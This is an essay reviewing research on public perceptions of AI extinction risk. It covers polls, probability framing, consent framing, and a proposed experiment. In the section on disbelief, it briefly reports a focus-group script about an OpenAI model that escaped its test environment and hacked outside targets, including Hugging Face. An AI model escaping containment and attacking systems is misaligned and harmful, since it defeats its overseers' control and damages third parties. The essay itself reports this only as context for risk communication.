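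This is good evidence that most Americans feel they have had little say in AI's arrival. It isn't evidence about how they view catastrophic risk, because respondents could have been thinking of a customer-service chatbot or a photo app. People can also want more control over AI and still be willing to use it. In the same survey, 73% would let AI help them with everyday tasks at least a little. The title of Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, describes this combination well.

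People who can't opt out of a risk as individuals can also have a say through governments and regulators. But in *Americans and AI 2026*, a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use it responsibly.

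In polls, "control" can also mean control of the technology itself. Dolan (2025) reports in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* that 45% of Brauner's German participants named human control and oversight as the most important aim for governing AI. A person could want engineers to be able to switch a system off without wanting a personal say in whether they build it.

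### Users who are also bystanders

More than a billion people use AI, so many people who hear that AI companies are imposing risks on them will also be those companies' customers. In the February 2026 survey, 49% of American adults used chatbots and 24% used them daily.

Some AI use is only partly chosen. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, a larger share than use chatbots. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had, and people can hardly choose to do something they don't know they are doing. Among employed adults, 38% used chatbots for tasks at work, and some of their managers may have required it.

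If choosing to use AI made people comfortable with all its risks, heavy users should be less worried than non-users about every risk. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July 2026 survey of 1,320 American adults, grouped by how often they had used AI in the past month. The table shows the percentage of each group who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

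| Effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much more positive than non-users about AI's overall effect and about education, where they may have seen benefits themselves, but they were just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. A person can lose a job to AI without ever using it, and being good with a chatbot may not prevent that. Opposition to a new data centre nearby was also similar, at 64% among non-users and 60% among both groups of users.

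These figures suggest that people can be enthusiastic about a use of AI they chose and still worry about harms that reach everyone. They don't show that using AI changes anyone's mind about it, since people who already liked it were probably more likely to use it.

People also tend to be more hopeful about themselves than about others. In the February survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society and 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. Part of that gap may come from people feeling able to manage their own exposure. The Italian workers generally thought they were less at risk from cyber threats than people of the same age and expertise, and those in information technology thought so most strongly. Katherine Ognyanova of Rutgers made a possibly related observation: "Use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge."

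Using a chatbot shows at most that the customer accepts the risks of the chatbot, not the danger from the company that makes it. A defender of the companies could argue that customers accept that danger too, because they pay for the research, know at least roughly what the companies are building, and could stop using chatbots. But a customer who stops is still exposed to a catastrophe, and the customer's choice can't count as agreement by a neighbour who has never used AI.

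### Nuclear power and vaccination

Nuclear power is the natural comparison for the danger of an AI catastrophe. In both cases, a few organisations run the technology, an accident could harm people who never agreed to the risk, and most of those people can't judge the danger for themselves. Nuclear power had become much less mysterious to Americans by 2013 than it was in 1978, but they still dreaded it more than anything else on the list. Concern about AI may also be persisting as the technology becomes more familiar. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026, even though many more people were using chatbots by then.

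The comparison with nuclear power fails in several ways, though. Millions of people talk to a chatbot every day and find it helpful, while hardly anyone deals with a reactor directly. Nuclear power has had famous accidents, which gave people something definite to dread. People who live near a reactor face more danger than people far away, and could in principle move. Lederberg complained in 1969 that he wasn't sure where he could emigrate to escape nuclear accidents, but moving would give no protection from an AI that could kill everyone.

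In 2013, Americans rated nuclear power above 5 out of 7 for both dread and deadliness, while generative AI's combined dread score in Italy was 4.39, not far above the midpoint. The scores come from different questionnaires and countries, so the size of the gap means little, but there is no sign yet that people dread chatbots as much as they dread reactors. A survey that asked about superintelligence might get very different ratings. All these surveys also predate September 2026, when Coxon's resignation brought the extinction debate to a much wider audience.

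Vaccination is a better comparison for ordinary use of AI. People can choose a vaccine or a chatbot for their own benefit, but the risk becomes imposed if a rule requires the vaccine or an employer requires staff to use an AI tool. With both technologies, most people also rely on companies and regulators to tell them what is safe.

Refusing a vaccine removes the risk of its side effects, but refusing to use AI does not protect a person from an employer's screening software or a frontier model. Vaccination also often protects other people, which is the usual argument for requiring it. A chatbot subscription does not protect other people from more powerful systems, and may help pay for building them.

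## How do people react to a stated probability of catastrophe?

A 10% chance of extinction within ten years, roughly Hubinger's estimate, is the same as about a 1% chance each year or a 1 in 35,000 chance each day, if the danger stays constant. Research on how people read such figures suggests that most readers would react differently to the three, even though they describe the same risk.

### The same risk in different formats

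Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment in which people estimated how deadly influenza is. Some estimated the death rate directly, and their average answer was 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others learned that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their average answer was 4,800, which is a far lower rate:

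$$\frac{4{,}800}{80{,}000{,}000} = \frac{6}{100{,}000}$$

The first group's answer was about 65 times the second's. Applied to 80 million cases, it would mean about 314,000 deaths a year. People presumably had no firm opinion about the death rate, so their answers depended heavily on how the question was asked.

The unit of time can matter as much. When Slovic and colleagues wrote, a fatal car accident happened about once in every 3.5 million trips that a person made, so not bothering with a seat belt on any one trip could seem reasonable. But people make about 40,000 trips in 50 years of driving, and the chance of dying on at least one of them is

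$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{3{,}500{,}000}\right)^{40{,}000} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1 in 100. The same calculation turns a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disabling injury per trip into a 33% chance over a lifetime. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts and air bags than people who considered a single trip. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, cites another study in which people read that their chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a belt.

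By the same logic, "10% within a decade" should alarm people more than "1 in 35,000 a day". But converting between the two is less reliable for AI than for cars, because AI systems change from month to month, while one car trip is much like the next. For AI, the average daily risk is therefore a poor guide to the risk on any particular day.

The way a list divides up causes, and what it leaves out, also affect estimates. Slovic and colleagues showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. People attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of faults when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. When the researchers left out branches that should have accounted for 39% of failures, people only about doubled their estimate for "all other problems", from about 8%, and professional mechanics did almost as badly. Someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe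 after reading a list of ways it could happen may therefore give a higher figure if the list is more finely divided, and may overlook whatever the list omits.

### When the picture matters more than the odds

Even a reader who fully understands a stated probability might react to a 1% chance of disaster much as they would to a 20% chance. Sunstein calls this "probability neglect." When a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is.

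*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) proposes that people think about a risk's likelihood and severity while also having an immediate feeling about it, such as dread. The feeling depends heavily on how vividly they can imagine the outcome. Because a mental image doesn't include the odds, someone who buys a lottery ticket imagines much the same win whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. So the feeling should appear once the outcome seems possible and then change little as the probability rises. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when thought and feeling conflict, people often act on the feeling.

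In one set of experiments, researchers measured people's heart rate and sweating during a countdown to a possible electric shock. Stronger shocks caused more arousal, but the probability of a shock made no difference unless it was zero. In another study, people said how much they would pay for various risky investments and how much each would worry them. The probabilities affected the prices people gave but had little effect on how much they worried.

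The best-known experiments are in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). In one, people imagined an experiment that might end in a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The table shows the median answers.

| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

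When the chance was 1%, people would pay more to avoid the shock than to avoid losing $20, but at 99% they would pay more to avoid losing the money. So the result can't simply mean that they thought the shock was worse. If only the average loss mattered, someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one, but the typical answer was 70 times that.

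### How well the experiments hold up

Another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments used hope instead of fear. Forty people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they were certain to get their choice, 35% preferred the kiss, but when they had only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% preferring the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely.

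That is a clear failure to replicate the kiss experiment. It is weaker evidence against the shock experiment, which Klein and colleagues did not repeat and which involved paying to avoid a painful outcome. Still, both experiments came from the same paper and tested the same idea, so the failure is a reason to trust the shock figures less.

*Money does not stink* provides better support because its participants faced real consequences. They gambled with unpleasant smells and with sums of money equal to what they would pay to avoid each smell. They were less sensitive to probability when gambling with smells than with money. A bad smell is very different from human extinction, but matching the sums to the smells makes it unlikely that participants simply cared more about the smells than the money.

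Sunstein's own experiment is less convincing. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. He set the risk at either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and described the cancer either plainly or in gruesome terms.

| Description | Would pay at 1 in a million | Would pay at 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $71 | $194 | $123 |
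| Gruesome | $133 | $241 | $108 |

Sunstein emphasises that the tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173% with the plain description but by only 81% with the gruesome one. This difference was not statistically significant. The increases in dollars were nearly equal, so the percentages differ mostly because the gruesome group started from a higher payment.

People can also be insensitive to probability without being emotional. In one study that Sunstein cites, people offered about the same insurance premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. All three probably seemed "very small". This explanation works less well for AI, because most people can tell 1% from 20%. If people reacted similarly to those two figures, dread would be a more likely cause than confusion about tiny numbers.

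Anger may also weaken the effect of probability. Sunstein describes a 1998 experiment by Sandman's group that compared radiation from nuclear waste with radon, a natural gas that can collect in houses. When both posed the same risk, people found the waste much more threatening. The difference was almost as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold increase in risk. People also responded to the waste in the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Sunstein treats this as evidence about strong emotion in general. But someone is responsible for nuclear waste and nobody for radon, so blame may have mattered more than a vivid picture of the harm.

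### An extinction probability is a judgement

Researchers could compare people's guesses about influenza with death records, but no such record exists for extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and that each figure is based on one person's assessment of factors such as how soon powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to align.

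These assessments differ enormously. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which suggests that a minority gave very high figures. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5% for extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points.

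The probability a message states therefore depends on whose estimate the writer chose. Sunstein reports that the economist Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting risk estimates from industry and government, and found that they gave more weight to the higher estimate, whichever side it came from. If people treat AI experts the same way, hearing both Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates would worry them more than hearing a single estimate halfway between the two.

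With estimates this uncertain, a person who reacts the same way to 10% and 25% is not necessarily making a mistake. Someone who shares Aaronson's limit of 2% would reject both. Sunstein also makes an exception when nobody can assign a probability, and thinks it may then be sensible to focus on the worst outcome. So similar survey reactions to two different figures would not by themselves show probability neglect. Researchers would also need to ask people how much risk they would accept.

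### How lay people answer

Most polls ask about extinction in words. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% called it somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 61% in the same survey thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since the two percentages add up to 114%, at least 14% of respondents called both outcomes likely. They may have thought that AI could destroy humanity without surpassing human intelligence, but it seems more likely that many people answered each question quickly and separately.

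In another poll, reported by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, a much lower share thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI: 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed around the start of June 2026. The gap may be another format effect, since the polls covered different groups and "destroy humanity" can mean something less final than "go extinct". It probably doesn't mean that opinion halved in the seven months between the polls.

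Only 6% of Jain's voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" overstates this, since a person can care a great deal about an issue that ranks third. Some voters may expect extinction to be far off, or think they can do nothing about it. Fear can also make people avoid a subject. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which visitors to a state fair saw films about smoking and lung cancer. Those who saw the most frightening film were less willing to have a chest X-ray, although they cut down on smoking more than the others.

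Later polls found widespread fear but didn't show how likely people thought catastrophe was. In mid-September 2026, after Coxon and others had issued their warnings, about two-thirds of Americans in one poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). "Moderate" might mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be concerned.

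Concern also depends on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in YouGov's most recent survey, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups had access to experts' estimates, so those estimates alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried.

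### An audience before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did ask for a number. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same survey before and after.

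Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

Most people didn't change their answer, even though the result sounds like a jump of 20 percentage points. Of the 89, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The people who had known little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down.

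These were unusual members of the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their median before the talk was ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and add that people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The assumption that nobody would restrain the companies probably raised the answers, and the choice of ranges may have raised them too. Five of the seven ranges were above 20%, and a person with no idea could pick the middle one, "roughly a coin flip". There was no comparison group that heard a different talk or none.

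The study provides better evidence of how people's probability estimates relate to their views on policy. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or higher, so at least 36% agreed while giving a lower probability.

### The case for giving a number

Stating a probability lets people compare AI with other risks, though format effects and probability neglect may be reasons to leave it out. In the seat belt example, the chance of dying in a car averaged about 0.02% a year, so a 1% yearly chance of extinction would be roughly 50 times as high. A reader could not work that out from the words "serious danger". A number can also change how people reason. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people deciding whether to buy a warranty consider the probability of a breakdown only if someone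 tells them what it is.

Slovic and colleagues were wary of such comparisons because they leave out things people care about, including choice, control and the potential for catastrophe. A car crash kills a few people, while the AI figure refers to everyone. In the nuclear waste experiment, comparisons with normal levels of risk reduced the effect of anger from the equivalent of a 4,000-fold increase in risk to about a 2,000-fold increase.

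People can also check a stated probability, at least in principle. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time but were right only 73%. The researchers could not have discovered this overconfidence if the participants had just said "I'm fairly sure".

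Checking a single estimate of extinction is much harder. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, another gives 1%, and we think they are equally likely to be right. The first expert then gives survival a 90% chance, and the second gives it 99%. If humanity survives the decade, the probability that the second expert is right rises only from 50% to $0.99/(0.99+0.90)$, or about 52%. A better test would be to ask both experts for the probabilities of many smaller events that should happen sooner, and count how often each is right.

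Leaving out a number can also look evasive. In the New Jersey experiments, the spokesman who wouldn't name the leaking chemicals made readers angry. An AI company that called the danger "serious" but refused to estimate it might do the same, especially if its own employees had already published estimates. But a single figure can seem more certain than it is. A range would help, although people tend to make their ranges too narrow. In several experiments, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but 20% to 50% of the answers fell outside them.

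Sunstein says that a government trying to raise concern about a real danger should describe the worst case and not emphasise statistics. If he is right about probability neglect, this would probably work, but it would work almost as well for a one-in-a-million danger as for a one-in-ten danger. Without a number, the public couldn't tell which it faced.

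## What do the findings predict about saying that AI risk is imposed without consent?

The rating studies compared different hazards, such as skiing and food preservatives. They did not test how people react to two descriptions of the same hazard, which we need to know to predict the effect of saying that AI risk is imposed without consent.

### From many hazards to one

The studies support a prediction about the consent frame only if four things are true:

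- The message makes readers think the risk is less voluntary than they thought before.
- A lack of choice causes people's reactions and doesn't just accompany other causes.
- Patterns in the average ratings of many hazards also hold for individual people thinking about one hazard.
- The message doesn't change readers' other opinions, such as how useful AI is or whether they trust the speaker.

All four are doubtful. Most Americans already say they have little or no control over whether AI enters their lives, so saying that nobody asked them may not tell them anything new. Sandman and colleagues point out that statistical analysis of hazard ratings can't establish cause, which is partly why they wrote fictional news stories instead.

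Inferring individuals' views from average ratings can also mislead, because patterns in the averages are often weaker among individuals. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* found this in Santiago, Chile, for ratings of both how risky and how acceptable a hazard seemed.

Even if all four assumptions held, the effect would probably be small. If a message moved the average rating of AI by 0.3 points towards "involuntary" on the seven-point scale, that would be a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, because the standard deviation of voluntariness across Fox-Glassman and Weber's 30 activities was 1.00. Gregory and Mendelsohn's coefficient of 0.39 for involuntariness and dread would imply that dread rises by $0.3 \times 0.39$, or about 0.12 standard deviations. In their analysis that also included fairness, benefits and catastrophe, the coefficient was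 -0.03, which would imply almost no change. The 0.3 is invented and the coefficients describe averages, so this is only a rough estimate.

*Tolerance for environmental health risks* (1986) is more relevant here because everyone in the study judged the same hazard, a copper smelter in Tacoma, Washington, that released arsenic. About 80% of the local residents at public hearings on air pollution filled in a questionnaire, and the analysis used 347 of their responses. Residents disagreed about how voluntary their exposure was, and their views on this were closely associated with how much risk they tolerated. Their tolerance was also closely associated with how much benefit they thought the smelter brought. But a resident who worked at the smelter might have tolerated the arsenic because of the wages, and called the exposure voluntary for the same reason.

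Experiments on medical decisions show that describing the same risk differently can change what people choose. In *The Risk Game*, Slovic describes one in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read the chances of surviving each treatment, such as 68% a year after surgery. Others read the same figures as chances of dying, such as 32%. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second, and the effect was just as strong for doctors. The two medical descriptions contained the same information, whereas saying that AI risk is imposed without consent adds a claim about what companies did. The experiment is a reason to take framing seriously, but we can't predict this frame's effect from it.

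### What each account predicts

The three accounts of why people object to involuntary risks make different predictions. The table shows how a reader's reactions should change under each account when a message about an AI catastrophe adds that nobody agreed to the risk.

| Reaction | If choice itself matters | If lack of choice stands in for other things | If people are judging a wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
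| Believed probability | No change | No change | No change, or a slight rise |
| Perceived risk | Uncertain | Little change | Some rise |
| Acceptable risk | Falls | Little change | May fall |
| Anger | Some rise | Little change | Large rise |
| Support for regulation | Rises among people who now find the danger unacceptable | Little change | Rises, even among people who think the danger is small |

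The choice account predicts that readers who are told AI risk is imposed without consent will accept less risk without changing their estimate of the danger. The effect on perceived risk is uncertain because the experiments disagree. In the Jülich study, people who couldn't choose their capsule complained more, but *Unpacking perceived control in risk perception* found that choosing a risk makes it seem larger. If that finding applies to AI, telling readers that they had no choice could make the danger seem slightly smaller.

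The proxy account predicts that adding "nobody agreed to this" to a message that AI could kill everyone will change little, because the message already describes something deadly, catastrophic and hard to escape, which leaves readers little more to dread. This argument is weaker if lack of choice mainly stands in for unfairness, because the frame could then draw attention to something new, that a few companies would collect the profits while everyone shared the danger. It is also weaker for milder risks. A job applicant who learns that an employer uses AI screening without asking applicants may come to dread it after concluding that there is no way to correct its mistakes.

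On the wrongdoing account, readers take the message as an accusation. Anger and the demand for regulation should rise because readers want somebody to stop the companies or hold them responsible. Acceptable risk might fall too, but it needn't. You could be furious with a stranger who walked into your house uninvited, even if you thought he almost certainly wouldn't take anything.

This account seems to imply that describing AI risk as imposed without consent won't change how likely people think harm is, since how a company treats people doesn't affect whether its software works. However, moral judgments do sometimes affect people's estimates of risk. In *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023) asked 841 Americans to rate the risk of infection in invented scenes. In one, a man gets stuck in a lift for 25 minutes with five strangers.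 Depending on the version, he is on his way to help an elderly neighbour whose air conditioning has failed, or to buy cocaine. His reason for going out doesn't affect his chance of infection in the lift, but across six such scenes people rated the risk 0.11 standard deviations higher when the reason was morally bad than when it was good.

Unlike Joe, who endangers himself, AI companies endanger other people. *No Child Left Alone* is closer to the AI case, because a parent's decision puts a child at risk. In six studies, the less acceptable the parent's reason for leaving a child alone, the more danger people thought the child was in. Readers who think that AI companies have behaved badly may likewise raise their estimate of the risk of a catastrophe, though probably not by much. Saying that the risk is imposed without consent could also lower readers' estimates, because O'Connor and colleagues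 found that people judged unintended exposure to the virus to be safer than intended exposure, and the public did not intend to expose itself to AI.

### Whose verdict could change?

If the choice account is right, a lower limit on acceptable risk will leave many people's verdicts unchanged. Suppose a woman would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if she had chosen the risk. Starr's ratio is unreliable, but if it described her exactly, she would accept only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance if the risk were imposed on her. Her verdict then depends on how likely she thinks the catastrophe is.

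| Probability she believes | Verdict if chosen | Verdict if imposed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Reject | Reject |
| 1 in 10,000 | Accept | Reject |
| 1 in 10 million | Accept | Accept |

A 10% risk is 100 times her higher limit, so she would reject it whether or not anyone had asked her. The consent frame changes her verdict only if she thinks the risk lies between the two limits. More generally, if $L$ is the greatest probability that someone would accept from a chosen risk, and $k$ is the ratio between the two limits, the frame can change the verdict only when the believed probability $p$ satisfies

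$$\frac{L}{k} < p \le L$$

With a ratio of 10 instead of 1,000, the woman's lower limit would be 1 in 10,000, and the range would be much narrower.

The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5%, which is 50 times her higher limit, so people who share her limits and believe estimates like that don't need an argument about consent to reject the risk. The argument also won't change the verdict of people who agree with LeCun that the danger is effectively zero. The frame should work best on people who, like her, think a catastrophe is very unlikely but not absurd.

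The range is higher for people who expect enormous benefits. Someone who hopes that AI will cure most diseases might accept a 20% chance of catastrophe if humanity had agreed to take it. With a ratio of 1,000, that person's limit for an imposed risk would be 0.02%, so a 10% risk would fall between the two limits. The consent frame could therefore also matter to optimists who accept the high risk estimates and want to go ahead anyway. They may be few, but they probably include some of the people building AI.

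This calculation treats opposition as yes or no, but the woman who rejects a 10% risk either way might sign a petition only after hearing that nobody had asked her. It also assumes that she has definite limits, and few people have probably thought about theirs. It doesn't apply to the wrongdoing account, on which people can object to a company's behaviour however small the probability of harm.

### What could weaken or reverse the effect

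**Disbelief.** Telling people that they never agreed to a danger does little to persuade them if they don't think the danger exists. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they disagreed with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their reasons included rejecting the idea that AI would cause extinction (23.4%) and believing that AI would remain under human control (8.8%). When Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, messages about existential risk did worse than those on every other theme in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and have no experience to compare with an AI takeover. Both explanations are plausible, but the test doesn't show whether they or simple disbelief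 produced the result.

Disbelief may be less of an obstacle when a message describes a real incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August. The first script used warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second replaced them with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then found future dangers much more plausible. The incident may not explain the whole change, because the second script differed in other ways, such as admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction. Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so disbelief should weaken the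 consent message's effect on acceptable risk more than its effect on support for regulation.

**Benefits.** People who expect to gain a great deal may forgive a company for not asking their consent. Consistent with this, Tacoma residents' tolerance of the smelter was closely associated with the benefits they saw in it. Comparisons between hazards give less consistent evidence. Acceptable risk rose modestly with benefit in the 1978 study, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of -0.19 and -0.12 in their two groups, neither distinguishable from zero. For AI, much depends on whether people believe the promised benefits. When Engagious tested an optimistic script, participants doubted many of its claims about health, food and the economy. A consent frame might do worse with readers who have seen AI help a relative, because they could think that asking everyone's permission would delay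 the next treatment.

**The reader's own use of AI.** A reader who pays for a chatbot might feel that "without consent" describes somebody else. The message could also sound like an accusation, since the reader's subscription helps pay for the research. Engagious found that "AI is making people dumber" persuaded few participants because users didn't think it was happening to them. It is harder for users to think of themselves as exempt from a catastrophe, which would kill skilled users along with everyone else. Using AI also doesn't seem to stop people from disliking it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were getting worse.

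Readers who trust AI developers to mean well may see nothing wrong with them going ahead without asking. Most people don't mind parents taking risks for their children without asking them, because they trust parents in this way. In the first New Jersey experiment by Sandman and colleagues, readers who distrusted the agency's spokesman also tended to rate the danger as more serious, with correlations of about 0.6 for both stories. The distrust may have caused the worry, or worried readers may have come to distrust him.

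Trust in authorities might even reverse the effect. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people about 33 societal risks. Their results contradicted an older finding that trust in authorities matters mainly to people who feel they know little about a risk. Exploratory analyses suggested that people who lack personal control over a threat depend more on powerful others to manage it. Emphasising how little say readers have could therefore make them rely more on the authorities, which would reassure readers who trust the authorities and make the rest feel worse. Reassurance is probably less common in the United States, where two-thirds of adults have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. In a 2023 survey cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 82% of voters didn't trust technology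 executives to regulate themselves.

Distrust can also stop anger from becoming support for regulation. In the Engagious groups, conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they were wary of bureaucracy, and some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal requirements in Europe depended largely on whether people thought existing rules were adequate. An angry reader who thinks the law is already strict, or that no law would work, may not ask for a new one.

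Some people may agree that nobody asked them about AI but be resigned to it, because they feel that nobody asks them about anything. A former teacher in Lancashire told researchers for *UK Compass*, a study of British attitudes to AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Trippenbach and colleagues think that many people see AI as part of a wider system that isn't working for them. They hope that this grievance will mobilise people, and Slovic reports that distrust is associated with political activism to reduce risks. But grievance may also make people give up. Readers of the New Jersey stories were hardly more willing to pay for a water test when the agency behaved badly, even though they disapproved of its behaviour. Resignation should therefore weaken people's actions more than their survey answers.

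A defender of the companies could reply that people have already consented, in the same way they consent to other risks in a democracy. Nobody agrees individually to the electricity grid or to other people's cars. Voters elect governments, governments set the rules, and a company that obeys them has, on this view, all the consent anyone can reasonably demand. If readers accept this argument, they will find it much less persuasive to hear that AI risk is imposed without consent.

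The reply is much stronger when a government has considered a risk and decided to allow it. A legislature that has never dealt with the danger of superintelligence hasn't obviously agreed to it, and voters in one country can't consent for people in another. Many Americans don't seem to think the present rules reflect their wishes. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes a survey in which 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% that it had done too much. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters wanted careful development but disagreed about who should regulate it. That disagreement makes it hard to say whose approval would count as theirs. If governments began licensing powerful models after a public debate, the reply would be more convincing, and the consent frame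 should have less effect.

### An experiment to test the predictions

An experiment could compare four messages about the same AI project. Two would say that companies began the project without asking the public, and two would say that they began it after voters approved it. In each pair, one message would say only that the project could kill everyone, and the other would add that experts put the chance of this at 10% within ten years. Each participant would read one message, chosen at random.

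The "chosen" version has to describe a collective decision, because nobody can opt in alone to a danger that would reach everyone. It also has to be fictional, so all participants would imagine a future project, and half would imagine that a worldwide referendum had approved it. The vote itself might suggest that the project is safe or useful, so every version should list the same benefits and state that experts' view of the danger hasn't changed. Participants should also say how they would have voted, since those who would have voted no might still feel that others had imposed the risk on them.

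After reading, everyone would answer questions about the five reactions in the table:

- the probability they give to a catastrophe, with options as low as 1 in 10 million
- how risky the project seems, from 0 to 100
- the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept
- how angry they feel
- whether they support regulation

For the last, the researchers could borrow a question from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which measured agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a seven-point scale. But if almost everyone agrees already, a message can't raise the average much. In a June 2026 survey for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A harder question, such as whether to halt the project even if this delayed new medicines by five years, would leave more room for change. Another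 option is the scale in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), which runs from strongly opposing to strongly supporting further AI development.

Participants should also rate how voluntary, controllable, catastrophic and fair the risk is. If the "imposed" messages don't make the risk seem less voluntary, the experiment hasn't tested whether voluntariness matters. If they also make the risk seem less controllable, any effect might come from that change instead.

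If describing AI risk as imposed without consent lowered the probability people would accept but made them little angrier, that would favour the choice account. If it made them angrier and more supportive of regulation without changing that probability, that would favour the wrongdoing account. If it made the risk seem less voluntary but changed none of the five reactions, the proxy account would look best.

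Comparing the messages with and without a number also tests the two accounts. On the choice account, the consent frame should change fewer verdicts when the message states a 10% risk, because most people who believe that figure will already put the risk above both of their limits. On the wrongdoing account, the frame should matter at least as much when the message includes the number, because imposing a danger seems worse when the companies know how large it is. In the third New Jersey experiment, readers judged the same official conduct more harshly when the spill was more dangerous.

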